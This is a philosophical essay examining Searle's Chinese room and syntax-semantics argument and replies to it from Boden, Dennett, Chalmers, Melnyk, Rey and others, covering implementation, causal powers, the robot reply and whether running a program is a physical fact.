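Even if Boden's toehold is real, it extends only to the machine's cells, the patterns in them and the operations the machine can perform. Sloman calls the difficulty of getting further the problem of semantic linkage. To use a symbol to refer to something, one seems to need some way of relating to that thing besides using the symbol. A circuit is enough for a memory cell but not for Vienna, and a direct causal connection can't be the answer in every case, because people also think about the dead and the imaginary. Sloman conjectured that all more sophisticated reference has to build on reference to things inside the machine, but he found it implausible that the story-reading programs of his time could think about parties or murders.

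The developers of procedural semantics hoped to build upwards from procedures, and *Natural language interface for an instructable robot* describes this approach for commands. The robot starts with primitive procedures, and a teacher uses English to define more complex ones in terms of them. This makes sense for things the robot can do, but it is less clear how it would work for a statement about a city.

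Jerry Fodor's *Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother* (1978) attacked the idea that carrying out instructions gives a program's symbols meaning. Dennett (1991), in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, describes the paper as aimed at AI in general and procedural semantics in particular. Fodor was one of the chief architects of the theory that thinking is computation, but he objected to treating a computer's translation of English into its own code as an account of what the English means. We can apply his objection to Schank's program, which had to answer whether the man ate the hamburger. The program turns this question into instructions to look in certain cells and check for a certain pattern. Those instructions are about cells and patterns rather than a man and a hamburger, so if the machine understands only the instructions, it has understood a different question.

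A defender of procedural semantics could instead connect words to procedures that deal with the outside world. The meaning of "restaurant" might be a procedure for recognising restaurants by checking for tables, menus and people eating. Fodor replied that this revives verificationism, the theory that a statement's meaning is the method of checking whether it is true. A convincing film set might pass every check. But we understand what it would mean for the set not to be a restaurant, so "restaurant" must mean something other than "passes these checks".

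The best reply to Fodor's point about translation is that the point would prove too much. When a woman wonders whether the man ate the hamburger, her neurons pass signals to one another, and no single neuron deals with hamburgers. We don't conclude that she is really wondering about neurons. Likewise, copying cell 5 to cell 9 might be a small part of tracking who ate what, and the larger structure could be about the meal even though no single instruction is. The reply is good, but it does little to help Boden, because it defends the possibility of machine thoughts by separating what they are about from what the individual instructions mean, and Boden found her toehold in the instructions.

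What the larger structure is about must then depend on something else. One suggestion is that a state means "restaurant" because of its connections to states for waiters, menus and bills. Rapaport has long defended a similar theory, in which understanding consists of links between symbols and concepts that are themselves symbols. This theory does not require him to deny that programs are syntactic, and *Computers Are Syntax All the Way Down* (Rapaport 2018) does not deny it. But two networks of connections could have the same shape and be about different things, just as the parity table fits both a count of 1s and a push-button lamp. Yorick Wilks, who defends AI accounts of meaning against Fodor in *The “Fodor”-FODOR fallacy bites back*, appeals both to the relations among representations and to their relation to the world as a whole. Fodor appealed only to relations with the world. According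 to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*, he held that the concepts behind our words have no internal structure and get their content from informational relations to things in the environment.

Sloman thought that human understanding also requires that what we understand *matters* to us, which neither kind of connection provides. He wrote that a machine with no desires or preferences of its own might understand enough to be "an utterly slavish servant", but nobody could trust it to run a company or look after children. Haugeland similarly held that sentences do nothing with what they mean and can't care whether they are true.

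A programmer could try to supply motives by writing more instructions, as Sloman hoped, but more instructions won't connect the number 38 to the customers in Vienna. To connect them, someone would have to install a sensor on the restaurant's door and wire it to cell 5, which would leave the instruction to copy cell 5 to cell 9 unchanged.

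## How does Searle answer, and does syntax do anything in a running machine?

Boden and Chalmers both argue from the fact that a program has effects when a machine runs it. Searle never denied this. He thought his argument had been about running programs from the start, and that running one adds nothing that could produce a mind.

### Did Searle overlook running programs?

In 1980 Searle called the man in the Chinese room "simply an instantiation of the computer program". Near the end of the same article, he granted that machines and even digital computers can think, since he counted people as both. He said the right question is whether instantiating the right program could by itself be sufficient for understanding, and he answered no.

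Searle's later wording is just as clear. In *Scientific American*, he described strong AI as the thesis that any system must think and feel, "provided only that it implements the right program". Dennett was therefore right to assume that Searle had not confused a running program with one on a shelf. But this shows only what Searle wanted to prove, and the premise he argued from could still be about something other than running programs.

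At the opening of the *Scientific American* article, Searle asks whether a machine could think just by implementing a program. He then says that this question is about the "abstract, computational properties of formal computer programs", not the causal properties of physical systems. A critic will object that he has changed the subject, since anything that implements a program is a physical system. A more charitable reading is that Searle thinks a system can gain from implementing a program only what the program's abstract properties provide. He gives an argument for this claim, which it needs.

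### What all the machines running a program share

The argument comes from a 2010 remark by Searle, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He wrote that the notion "same implemented program" defines an equivalence class that we specify independently of any particular physical realisation. An equivalence class is a set of things that are the same in some chosen respect, such as all the clocks that show noon. The class for the parity program contains the relay, the clerk with her board, and everything else that runs the four rules. Searle added that such a specification leaves out the brain's biological powers to cause mental processes.

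If P is a program that supposedly suffices for a mind, we can spell out his reasoning like this:

1. If running P is sufficient for a mind, then everything that runs P has a mind because it runs P.
2. So what gives these systems their minds must be something they all have in common.
3. All that they must have in common is a form.
4. A form is not sufficient for a mind.
5. Therefore, running P is not sufficient for a mind.

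This argument is better than the original because it is about running systems from the start, so "program" keeps the same meaning throughout. Steps 1 and 2 only spell out what strong AI means, and Searle can support step 4 with premises 2 and 3.

The 1980 article already contains a method for finding what the systems have in common. Searle argues that the special causal properties of one realisation are irrelevant to the program, because the same program can always have another realisation that lacks them. The relay's electromagnet and the clerk's eyesight can't be what makes them parity machines, since each system works without the other's feature. Searle also mentions Joseph Weizenbaum's description of a computer made from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. Once we rule out every feature that some implementation lacks, what remains is what running the program guarantees.

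The method is sound, and it limits what supporters of strong AI can appeal to. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, replying to Searle in *Scientific American*, compared him to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't be electromagnetic waves. They suggested that symbols might produce understanding in a way that isn't obvious to a person shuffling them. Searle replied that his own computers give off heat and a humming noise, and that nothing in logic prevents them from giving off consciousness too. But the consciousness would then come from the hardware, and according to strong AI the hardware doesn't matter. This reply works against anyone who hopes the physics of computers will turn out to be special.

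The method also causes trouble for Dennett. In *Fast Thinking*, he imagines two machines that run the same program, one about a million times slower than the other. Only the fast one could guide a body through the world, and he is willing to call it a mind, but not the slow one. He presents this as a defence of strong AI. Yet the slow machine runs the program too, so by his own account running the program is not sufficient for a mind, unless having the right program includes running it at the right speed. Dennett mentions that option, but a table of transitions does not specify a speed.

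### A causal pattern is more than a form

The weak point in Searle's argument is step 3. The relay and the clerk share a causal pattern as well as a form, because in each of them a 1 causes a switch and a 0 does not. The sheet of paper with the table on it displays the same form, but nothing on it switches. If parity machines had only their form in common, the sheet would be a parity machine too.

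We can describe a causal pattern without naming a material. A valve is anything that opens and closes to control a flow, whether it is a brass tap or a flap of tissue in the heart. A lever is a rigid bar that turns on a pivot, and it can be steel or oak. Levers of both materials share a physical way of working, and both can lift things. In the same way, the description of a parity machine is abstract, but the switching it describes is a physical process.

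Searle groups systems by what they can do. He holds that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to a brain's, and he compares this to saying that an electric engine needs as much power as a petrol engine to drive a car as fast. In a 1990 letter to The New York Review of Books, he denied believing that a computer would lack consciousness because it was made of transistors instead of neurons, and wrote that what matters is whether a system has the relevant causal powers. This requirement also defines a class of systems without naming a particular material. If defining a class that way were enough to show that its members share only a form, Searle's own requirement for having a mind would be purely formal.

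Searle answers this in his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), by contrasting computers with carburettors, which mix air and fuel for an engine. A carburettor can be brass or steel, but nobody says you could make one out of pigeons, because we define carburettors by a physical effect. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn did say that trained pigeons could peck as a Turing machine, the simple abstract computer that Alan Turing described. Searle concludes that computers can be made of almost anything because their physics, unlike a carburettor's, is irrelevant, except that it has to let us assign 0s and 1s and transitions between them.

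The contrast is real, but the exception is larger than Searle suggests. A flock of pigeons that pecks in the wrong order is not running the program, and neither is a flock that pecks correctly but would have gone wrong with a different input. The definition of a carburettor specifies what kind of effect it must have, whereas a program specifies only how a system's states must depend on one another and on its inputs. Both are causal requirements. Supporters of strong AI must therefore claim that a mind, unlike a carburettor, needs only the right pattern of dependence. Searle has not refuted that claim, because premise 3 is about symbols and their rules, whereas step 4 would have to be about causal patterns.

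In *Scientific American*, Searle dismisses the idea that brain-like networks, whose many units work at the same time, might understand when an ordinary computer does not. He argues that a serial machine can do any computation a parallel machine can, one step after another. This is true if "the same computation" means giving the same outputs for the same inputs, but machines can do that while running different programs. Suppose a second clerk writes every digit she receives on a long strip of paper, and counts the 1s on the strip each time to decide whether the lamp should be on. Her lamp lights at the same steps as the relay's. But the relay does not run her program, because her program has a different state for every sequence of digits and the relay has only two positions. A supporter of strong AI who thinks minds depend on the pattern inside a system can therefore reject Searle's inference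 from the serial machine to the parallel one.

Searle adds a separate example, the Chinese gym, in which a hall full of English speakers carry out the operations of the network's units. No one in the gym understands Chinese, and he says the system as a whole has no way to learn what the words mean. This example does concern the pattern inside the system, but it relies on our reaction to the gym and not on the equivalence of serial and parallel machines.

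### Control powers

The dispute about which causal powers matter began well before these replies. In April 1982 Searle reviewed *The Mind's I*, an anthology that Dennett had edited with the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. He quoted the editors' view that a thinking machine's causal powers would come from its design and programs, not from its materials. Dennett responded in June with a letter to *The New York Review of Books*, which printed it with Searle's reply.

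Dennett made the implementation objection in the letter, two years before the Cole paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia credits with it. He agreed that a purely formal program has no causal powers of its own, but said that once someone realises it in hardware and connects the hardware to the world, it can run an oil refinery, make out pay cheques or guide a nuclear missile. He called these "control powers" and stressed that they are real. A computer that controls a refinery is not simulating anything, unlike one that runs Searle's simulated rainstorm.

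According to Dennett, Searle had admitted in conversation that a programmed silicon chip could in principle have all of a human brain's powers to control the body. Searle still thought that the body might lack a mind, because the chip might lack the brain's *other* causal powers. Dennett asked where the effects of these other powers would show up. If the effects are physical, outsiders should be able to detect them. If only the subject can detect them, by introspection, Searle seems to be some kind of dualist, someone who believes that minds are not physical.

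Searle replied that there was no mystery, because neurons cause thirst, which is a feature of the brain at a higher level than the single neuron, just as molecules make water liquid and liquidity is a feature of the water. He saw nothing absurd in two systems behaving identically when only one had a mind. A steam locomotive and an electric locomotive can pull the same train at the same speed while working on different principles.

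The locomotives are a good answer to someone who thinks only behaviour matters. They are less effective against a supporter of strong AI who cares about the program, because two machines running the same program also share an internal pattern of causes. Anyone who opens the two locomotives will find a boiler in one and a motor in the other, and can explain how each turns the wheels. Searle gives no comparable explanation of what the brain's extra powers do, beyond the claim that the brain produces mental states. Years later, in another letter to The New York Review of Books, Chalmers called the requirement that a conscious system have the right causal powers "true, but trivial and entirely unhelpful".

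Searle's best evidence that the brain's materials matter is how specific its mechanisms are. In *Scientific American* he gives the example of thirst, some kinds of which arise when angiotensin II makes certain neurons in the hypothalamus fire. This explains how brains produce thirst, but it leaves open whether the neurons do so because of their chemistry or because of how their firing depends on and affects other events. The example therefore also fits the view of the psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the relevant powers apparently lie in the brain's "patterns of interconnectivity".

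### The argument that syntax causes nothing

In his 1990 address, Searle went further and argued that a program has no causal powers of its own even in a running machine. His target was cognitivism, his name for the view that the brain is a digital computer. A cognitivist can reject strong AI, for example by holding that the brain computes but a mind needs something more. The argument still bears on the implementation objection, because critics such as Chalmers hold that running a program has effects that could matter to a mind.

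Searle expects a causal explanation in science to identify a mechanism that produces the thing we want to explain, as the germ theory of disease does. Cognitivists promise a similar explanation, in which the brain's programs are the mechanism and the neurons are merely hardware. But Searle thinks that the 0s and 1s of these programs exist only for someone who interprets physical states as digits. In his view, only the hardware is really there, so an implemented program "has no causal powers other than those of the implementing medium". He concludes that there is no separate program level at which anything could cause thought.

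Much of this is right. The coil moves the relay's contact, just as Olivier's arm moves the sword, and the parity program does not add a second pull. But a program with no causal powers *beyond* those of the medium can still make a difference, because what the medium can do depends on how its parts are arranged. If the electrician moves the lamp's wire from the right-hand terminal to the left-hand one, the lamp will light for even numbers of 1s instead of odd ones, although the coil, the contact and the lamp are unchanged. The effects of the arrangement are effects of the medium, and they are also what the critics mean by the effects of running the program.

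Searle had already conceded something close to this. In 1980 he wrote that formal properties have no causal powers by themselves "except the power, when instantiated, to produce the next state", and he made the same exception for symbols ten years later. A parity machine only has to produce the right next state for each input. If we grant the relay that power at every step and for every possible input, we have granted it the whole causal pattern. Searle could still deny that such a pattern is enough for a mind, but he could no longer do so on the grounds that the pattern has no causal power.

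The address also distinguishes the clerk from the relay. Searle thinks that when a person consciously follows a program's rules, the program level is real and causes the output. The clerk moves her counter because she has read the rule and means to obey it, whereas the relay only behaves as if it were following rules. On this view, whether a program causes anything depends on how it is implemented. But the man in the Chinese room is like the clerk, so his program does have a causal role, and according to Searle he still understands no Chinese. The claim that syntax causes nothing therefore can't explain why the room fails to produce understanding.

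### Explaining what a computer does by its program

Searle notices the obvious difficulty that we often explain a computer's behaviour by naming its program. His example uses two text editors, vi and emacs. Pressing the x key deletes a letter when vi is waiting for a command, but normally types an x in emacs. If pressing x deletes a letter, it seems perfectly correct to say that this happened because the computer was running vi.

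Searle answers that when we explain a machine's behaviour by its program, we are really relying on a pattern in that behaviour and on the programmer's intentions. If we know that a machine follows a certain pattern, we can predict its later stages from its earlier ones, and we know that some cause is responsible for the pattern. If we know that someone programmed the machine, we can explain its behaviour by that person's intentions. Searle compares this to saying that a book begins with a remark about happy families because it is Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina* and not Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*.

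The comparison overlooks the fact that what a computer does next depends on which key someone presses, while a novel's first sentence stays the same whatever its reader does. Loading emacs instead of vi physically changes the machine, so the same key then has a different effect. The programmers' intentions explain how the machine got into that state, but the programmers don't have to keep intending anything for the x key to work. Even if a freak accident had wired up our relay, its lamp would still light after an odd number of pulses.

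Searle could say that we should then explain the lamp by the relay's physical structure and leave the program out. We can, but there is also a shorter explanation, that each pulse switches the contact and the lamp is on when the contact is on the right. We can use it to work out which changes would affect when the lamp lights. A spring that returned the contact to the left would, but an aluminium coil that pulled as strongly as the copper one would not. The shorter explanation gives real causes without every physical detail, and most of it also applies to the clerk's board.

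Searle offers two examples against explanations of this kind. In one, a word-processing program simulates a typewriter very well, but nobody thinks that typewriters work by running word-processing programs. He is right, and the example is a fair warning to psychologists who write a program that matches people's answers and then assume that the brain runs it too. But a typewriter and a word processor are alike only in what happens when someone presses a key. A typewriter has no internal states like those the program goes through, so it doesn't implement the program.

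The other example is a 1959 study of the frog's visual system, which Searle quotes to show that the program is irrelevant once we understand the biology. The passage he quotes describes a type of nerve fibre that discharges when a sharp edge of any shape moves into its field and stops there. It names the kind of fibre, but most of it describes what the fibre responds to and what it ignores. An electronic detector could respond in the same way, so the passage is weak support for the view that only the brain's materials explain what the brain does.

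### Solid tables and running programs

Searle's account of the brain makes his argument about syntax harder to accept. In *Why I am not a property dualist* (2002), he repeats what he told Dennett in 1982, that neurons cause mental phenomena, which are higher-level features of the brain. He thinks these features have effects. The clerk's conscious decision to follow a rule is one such feature, and he holds that it explains why she moves the counter.

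A table's solidity keeps a cup from falling through it, but it has no causal powers beyond those of the table's molecules as they are bonded together. If this doesn't make solidity causally idle, then having no powers beyond those of its hardware doesn't make a running program idle either. If it does, thirst and the clerk's decision are idle too, since they are features of neurons in the way that solidity is a feature of molecules. *Searle on consciousness and dualism* makes a similar objection to his theory of the mind. Searle denies being an epiphenomenalist, someone who thinks that consciousness has causes but no effects, but the paper argues that his assumptions leave consciousness with no interesting causal role in the physical world.

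Searle needs a difference between solidity and running a program, and the address contains one. A table is solid whether or not anyone is looking at it, whereas he thinks a voltage is a 1 only for someone who treats it as a 1. But if he relies on this difference, the point about causal powers is no longer a separate objection, because it depends on the claim that a machine runs a program only if an observer treats it as running one.

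## Can the argument be rebuilt to cover running programs?

Searle may not need the claim that syntax causes nothing. In 1996 Melnyk rebuilt the syntax-semantics argument so that it concerns running machines throughout and allows their states to cause one another. Melnyk considers this Searle's best argument against strong AI, but thinks it fails because it depends on an account of what it is to run a program that Searle never defended.

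### An argument about running machines

Melnyk reads strong AI as a claim about necessity: there is some program such that no possible machine could run it without thinking about Vienna. We can put his reconstruction in six steps:

1. If strong AI is true, then running some program is enough, in every possible case, for thinking about Vienna.
2. A thought about Vienna has a content, so running the program would have to make some state of the machine be about Vienna.
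3. A machine runs a program if and only if its states follow one another as the program's rules require, both in what actually happens and in what would happen in other circumstances.
4. So running a program does nothing for a machine's states except relate them to one another.
5. No relations among symbols are enough to make any of them be about Vienna, or about anything else.
6. Therefore, no program is such that running it is enough for thinking about Vienna.

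Step 2 relies on premise 2, step 4 adapts premise 1 to running machines, and step 5 is premise 3. The symbols in step 5 are the machine's own states, since Melnyk uses "symbol" for more or less anything that we can identify without knowing what it means. The relay's two contact positions are symbols in this sense.

Step 3 is the main addition. If a machine's transitions match the program's, nothing else about the machine matters. Melnyk infers that Searle accepts this account, partly because it would give Searle a reason to believe premise 1 and partly because it is the usual one. John Haugeland presents it in a textbook, and William Lycan calls a closely related account "the going notion". Searle needs the account to be true of every kind of program because he concludes that no program is enough for a mind.

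Chalmers's charge of equivocation does not apply to this version. He objected that premise 1 is about abstract programs while the conclusion is about machines, but steps 3 and 4 are already about machines. Both steps are compatible with the relay having a coil and lighting a lamp. They imply only that the coil contributes to running the parity program by making the contact move at the right times.

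Step 5 still needs more support than Melnyk gives it. His examples are Russian grammar and the letters of predicate logic, and in neither case do the symbols affect one another. Searle's argument about what all implementations have in common had the same difficulty, because a causal pattern is more than a form. To support step 5, we need an example in which the symbols do affect one another but their meaning is still undetermined.

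### Coins and votes

The parity machine is such an example. The electrician could connect the relay to a parking meter, so that each coin sends a pulse and the lamp is lit whenever the number of coins is odd. She could instead connect it to a button in a council chamber, so that each yes vote sends a pulse. Neither connection changes the four rules or how the relay would respond to any series of pulses. Nothing inside the relay makes its right-hand position stand for an odd number of coins rather than an odd number of votes. If she leaves the relay on her workbench and sends it pulses at random, that position stands for neither. The relay has the whole causal pattern that the program specifies, but that pattern does not determine what its states are about.

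A larger program would fit fewer things. If it had states for Vienna's streets, trams and opera house, all connected in the right ways, nobody could mistake it for a vote counter. But there could be an exact duplicate of Vienna on a distant planet. A machine there could run the same program as a machine here, step for step, without ever having had any contact with our Vienna. If the two machines think about a city at all, each presumably thinks about the one it has dealt with. So running a program, however detailed, does not guarantee a thought about Vienna.

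### The robot reply

An obvious remedy is to connect the computer to the world. In 1980 Searle called this proposal the robot reply and attributed it to researchers at Yale. They suggested putting a computer inside a robot that could see through a television camera and use its arms and legs to walk about and hammer nails. They thought such a robot would genuinely understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Boden, Dennett and Jerry Fodor among those who have endorsed some version of the reply. Melnyk treats the robot's body as only a vivid way of presenting the philosophical idea that a computer's state can be about Vienna if it depends on Vienna in the right way.

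Searle answered that anyone who makes this reply tacitly concedes that the program is not enough, because they add causal relations with the outside world to it. Some of his critics agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Fodor granted in 1980 that running the same program as a brain is not enough to have that brain's beliefs. The philosopher Tim Crane thinks that meaning might arise if the outside world affected the room, and he admits that this "concedes that thinking cannot be simply symbol manipulation".

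Searle also argued that the robot would understand no more than the original computer. He imagined himself inside the robot, still matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he passes out move the robot's legs, but he does not know this. He understands nothing new, because the camera has only given him more symbols to match.

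Fodor replied that a man in the robot's head provides the wrong kind of causal connection, and that Searle couldn't infer from this one case that every connection would fail. Searle challenged him to say what the right kind would be. You can connect the symbol for egg foo yung to egg foo yung in any way you like, he said, and the man still won't know what it means. If the man became aware of the connection, he could interpret the symbol, but his awareness would already be a mental state with content, which is what Fodor was trying to explain.

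Searle's answer requires too much of a causal connection. A toddler learns to recognise dogs without knowing how her eyes and brain connect her to them, and without anyone inside her head noticing the connection. The man's ignorance shows that he does not learn Chinese, but the robot reply is about the robot. Melnyk is inclined to agree with the philosopher Kim Sterelny that it is unclear whether the whole system, including the man and the connections, lacks understanding.

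Melnyk's own criticism, which does not depend on anyone's reaction to the man in the robot, is that premise 3 covers only relations among symbols. A robot's symbols also have relations to things that are not symbols, so to show that no robot could think, Searle would need the stronger premise that no relations among symbols, *or between symbols and other things*, are enough to give any symbol a meaning. That premise doesn't follow from premise 3, and the examples that support premise 3 don't support it. The student of Russian grammar, for example, learns only how words go together, and never sees anyone point at a dog and say the Russian word for it.

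The stronger premise would also rule out theories of human thought such as Dretske's and Fodor's, which try to explain what our mental states are about by their causal or lawlike connections with things in the world. Searle may be right to reject such theories, but premise 3 gives him no reason to.

This is the most useful part of Melnyk's paper because it shows that the syntax-semantics argument does not extend to computers with the right connections to the world. But it does not answer Searle's first complaint, since he can still say that these connections are additional to the program.

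### Building the world into the program

To meet that complaint, Melnyk rejects step 3. He proposes that a machine runs a program only if its transitions match the program's rules and some of its states have particular causes in the outside world. His deliberately crude example is a program whose first input state must depend on red objects and whose second must depend on round ones. A machine with matching transitions would not be running that program if its input states had other causes.

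We could define a coin-parity program in the same way. It has the same four rules as the parity program, but also requires input 1 to be a state that coins cause. The relay runs this program in the parking meter but not in the council chamber.

If some programs are like this, step 4 is false, because running one of them relates a machine's states to coins as well as to one another. Premise 1 then fails for running machines, and premise 3 no longer conflicts with strong AI. Searle's complaint about the robot reply also fails, since the connections to the world are now part of running the right program. Melnyk adds that such programs are still formal in the sense of Searle's 1980 article, since the machine still responds to the shapes of its symbols, not their meanings. He suspects Searle may have confused this harmless kind of formality with the kind his argument requires.

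This account may still allow multiple realisability, the idea that physically very different machines can run the same program. Melnyk grants that the account makes programs harder to run. But perhaps only the input states need connections to the world, and many different mechanisms can provide the same connection. In our example, a coin could press a lever or interrupt a beam of light, or a clerk could watch the slot and press a button. The coin-parity program could therefore still run on brass, silicon or a clerk's board.

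Melnyk thinks his account has the advantage of being more demanding than the standard definition. Searle remarked that on the standard definition the wall behind him was running the WordStar word processor, and Melnyk takes this as a sign that the definition is too easy to satisfy. He says we can make sense of a wall running WordStar only if we imagine connecting it to something like a keyboard and a printer. This is a fair point about word processors, but a keyboard connects a machine to keystrokes, not to whatever the user is writing about.

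### What Turing required

Melnyk needs only a plausible alternative to the account of running a program in step 3, because the syntax-semantics argument is inconclusive if Searle has no good reason to prefer that account. He doesn't claim that his alternative is the one correct account. The closest thing to a reason that Melnyk finds in Searle's work is that the step 3 account comes from Turing, so he looks for it in Turing's best-known papers.

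Turing's 1936 paper is about computable numbers, those whose decimals someone could calculate "by finite means". To make this precise, he described a machine with a finite number of states and simple operations, modelled on a person who calculates by following rules. Someone subtracting, for example, may cross out a 9, write an 8 in its place and put a small 1 beside the next digit. Melnyk points out that the machine must be finite and obey its rules, but that neither requirement prevents the rules from mentioning particular things in the world. He finds no passage in which Turing says that a match of structure is enough.

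He also argues that Turing sometimes took more than a match for granted. Melnyk reads "P1", one of the machine's instructions, as telling it to print an expression that stands for the number 1, or at least one that we can treat as standing for it. He asks what would entitle Turing to say that the machine computes a number if "P1" were only an instruction to print a certain shape. In the 1950 paper, Turing imagined a machine that answers questions in English well enough to pass for a person. A machine with the same structure but with flashing lights for inputs and outputs could not play this game, so the description of the machine must specify English sentences.

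Chalmers reads Turing's 1936 paper in the opposite way. He says Turing defined his machines purely by patterns of symbols and the mechanisms that transform them, with no conditions about meaning. As evidence, he mentions machines with randomly chosen rules, which are still Turing machines even though there may be no sensible way to interpret what they do as being about anything.

Chalmers has the stronger case, at least on Turing's 1936 paper. The machine can print a stroke because its rules specify the stroke's shape, and we can then read a row of strokes and circles as the digits of a number. Even if Melnyk is right about "P1", his example does not support his argument, because the number 1 cannot cause anything in a machine, and so an output that stands for it is quite different from an input that depends on red things. The 1950 game does require the machine to output English text, but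 the machine receives its questions as typed characters, and the characters in a question about hamburgers come from a typist, not from a hamburger. Turing's papers therefore give little support either to Searle's step 3 as an account of all programs or to Melnyk's appeal to programs that specify what their inputs are about.

### Does this rescue strong AI or redefine it?

In 1980, critics suggested that engineers might one day build devices with whatever causal powers thinking requires, and that this too would be artificial intelligence. Searle replied that they were trivialising strong AI by redefining it, since he had been attacking the precise thesis that mental processes are computational processes over formally defined elements. A defender of Searle can raise the same objection against Melnyk.

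Melnyk answers that "program" is a vague word. In its everyday sense, a program is a set of simple rules that accomplish some task if followed strictly, and both his account and Searle's make this more precise. If neither account is objectively better, Searle has chosen the one that suits his argument. Melnyk also uses "programming" broadly enough to include wiring a machine, as engineers did with the first computers. In this sense, installing a sensor on the door of the restaurant in Vienna and connecting it to cell 5 can count as part of programming the computer.

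The word is vague, but Melnyk's account still fits it less well than the other does. Suppose the electrician tests her parking-meter relay in the workshop by sending it pulses by hand. Most people would say that she is running the program on test data. Melnyk's account implies that she is not running the coin-parity program, because no coins are involved. It also implies that she will start running it when she installs the relay in the meter, although nothing inside the relay will have changed.

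If a program's definition can include requirements about the world, it is also hard to say which requirements to allow. A program could be defined so that its third state must be a thought about Vienna. Strong AI would then be true, but only because someone had written the thought into the definition. Melnyk avoids this by allowing only causal connections, and he hopes we will one day learn which ones matter from a complete theory of what mental states are about. Until we have that theory, we can't say which program a thinking machine would have to run, or how to check whether a machine is running it.

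Melnyk and Searle could agree on every fact about the relay, the meter and the coins and still disagree about whether the connection to the coins is part of the program, because that depends on how we define "program". Their more important disagreement is about whether the right rules and the right connections would *together* be enough for thought, and it remains whichever definition we choose. Melnyk concedes that anyone who accepts both step 3 and strong AI in Searle's sense is mistaken. His account shows how to state a different thesis that the syntax-semantics argument does not refute, but it is reasonable to call that thesis strong AI only if we count sensors as part of the program.

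### What the brain gets from its surroundings

Chalmers defends strong AI without changing the definition, on which a match of structure is enough, and he warns against building meaning into it. He says we understand meaning so poorly that it needs a foundation itself and can't serve as one for computation. When engineers check that a computer runs its program, they check its causal organisation and don't ask what its states are about. Melnyk builds in causes, not meanings, so this objection doesn't apply to him directly. But he would need a theory of meaning to choose the causes, so he faces much the same difficulty.

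Chalmers therefore has to accept that running a program does not guarantee a thought about Vienna, but he replies that the same is true of having a brain. If a woman on the distant planet had a brain exactly like that of a woman in our Vienna, she would presumably be thinking about the duplicate city. Knowledge depends even more obviously on the surroundings, since nobody can know that it is raining when it isn't. Chalmers concludes that computation has to make only "the same contribution that the brain makes", and that the environment can supply the rest. On this view, Searle's charge that the robot reply concedes his point is a weak objection, because a neuroscientist would have to concede the same about neurons.

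Searle would not make it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, many philosophers of the period came to think that meaning depends on causal connections with the world. Hilary Putnam argued in 1981 that a brain in a vat, which receives all its signals from a computer, could not wonder whether it was a brain in a vat, because its words "brain" and "vat" would not refer to brains or vats. Searle resisted this trend and continued to regard meaning as subjective and connected with consciousness. He can therefore say that the two women's brains give them everything they need for thought, whereas a program does not. But then he cannot use the duplicate Vienna against computers. He needs a reason to think that brains contribute something to meaning that a running program could not, and step 5 doesn't provide one.

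Chalmers's answer has a gap. Even if the environment determines which city someone is thinking about, her brain may still have to determine that she is thinking about anything at all. Some philosophers believe that thoughts have narrow content, a part of their content that depends only on what is inside the head and that the two women would share. Chalmers says that computation will determine a belief's narrow content if there is such a thing. If there isn't, a machine that had never had any contact with the world might run the right program and have no contents at all. By premise 2, it would then have no mind, and strong AI as Searle defined it would be false because the program alone would not always be enough. A brain in the same situation would be no better off, so this would not show that brains have an advantage over computers.

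### Organisation and connections together

A connection to the world is not enough on its own. The relay in the parking meter responds to coins, but it is hard to believe that it has thoughts about them. It cannot use its state to work out that the meter is nearly full or to decide that someone should empty it. If a thought about coins requires both a connection with coins and an organisation that uses the resulting states, we should not expect either to produce it alone.

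According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, in 1986 the American philosopher Georges Rey combined the robot reply with the view that the whole system, not the man inside it, understands. He noted that an isolated room is not functionally equivalent to a Chinese speaker, who also perceives things and acts on them. In 2002 he sketched "a modest mind" that perceives, draws deductive and inductive inferences, and makes decisions based on its goals and its representations of the world. This mind handles Chinese by translating it into and out of its own internal representations, which are true or false.

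Rey thinks a rule book that covers only Chinese conversation is far too little, because the rules must also relate the Chinese characters to the inputs and outputs of the programs for the speaker's other mental processes. In a review of *Views into the Chinese Room*, the 2002 collection in which Rey's sketch appeared, Rapaport concludes from this that the room would need several books, probably with several people following them at once.

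Melnyk objected to Rey's earlier version on the grounds that links between programs don't ensure any link with the outside world. That is true if all the programs just move symbols around, but one of the programs in the modest mind is for perception. If the character for "hamburger" is linked to a perceptual program, and hamburgers in front of the camera affect that program, then the character is linked to hamburgers through it.

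Rapaport would reject an earlier step. He argues that once a machine has converted what its sensors detect into internal signals, those signals can stand in for the outside things, so meaning remains a matter of relations inside the machine. His view would let a supporter of strong AI reject step 5 without conceding anything to Searle. But the signals from the real Vienna and from its duplicate could be exactly alike, so relations among signals and symbols cannot explain why a thought is about one city and not the other.

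Rey holds that to explain what his modest mind does, we would have to attribute to it the same mental states as to a normal Chinese speaker. Searle had partly agreed in 1980, when he accepted that we would find it irresistible to attribute thoughts to a robot that behaved just like a person if we knew nothing more about it. But he said that we would stop as soon as we learned that a formal program produced its behaviour. He assumed that an explanation by the program would replace the explanation by thoughts. We don't make that assumption about people. If a neuroscientist explained exactly how a woman's neurons made her reach for a glass of water, we would not conclude that she hadn't been thirsty.

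## Is it a fact about a physical system that it runs a given program?

The implementation objection assumes that running a program is a matter of causes and effects. But suppose a system runs a program whenever its physical states can be matched to the program's states, and such matches are so easy to find that any wall runs every program. Then learning that a computer runs some program would tell us nothing about its causes and effects, since a wall would run it too. The critics could no longer say that a program gains causal powers when a machine runs it. The result would be even worse for strong AI, because if running some program is enough for a mind, every wall has a mind.

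### The wall and the rock

In his 1990 address, Searle argues that nobody who opens a computer finds 0s and 1s, only things that we can treat as 0s and 1s. He infers that on the usual definition everything is a digital computer, including stomachs, the solar system and the state of Kansas, because we can describe anything in terms of 0s and 1s. He adds that a sufficiently complex object will run any program we like. He says his wall was running WordStar, because the movements of its molecules contain some pattern with the same structure as the program, and that a big enough wall would run any program that his brain runs.

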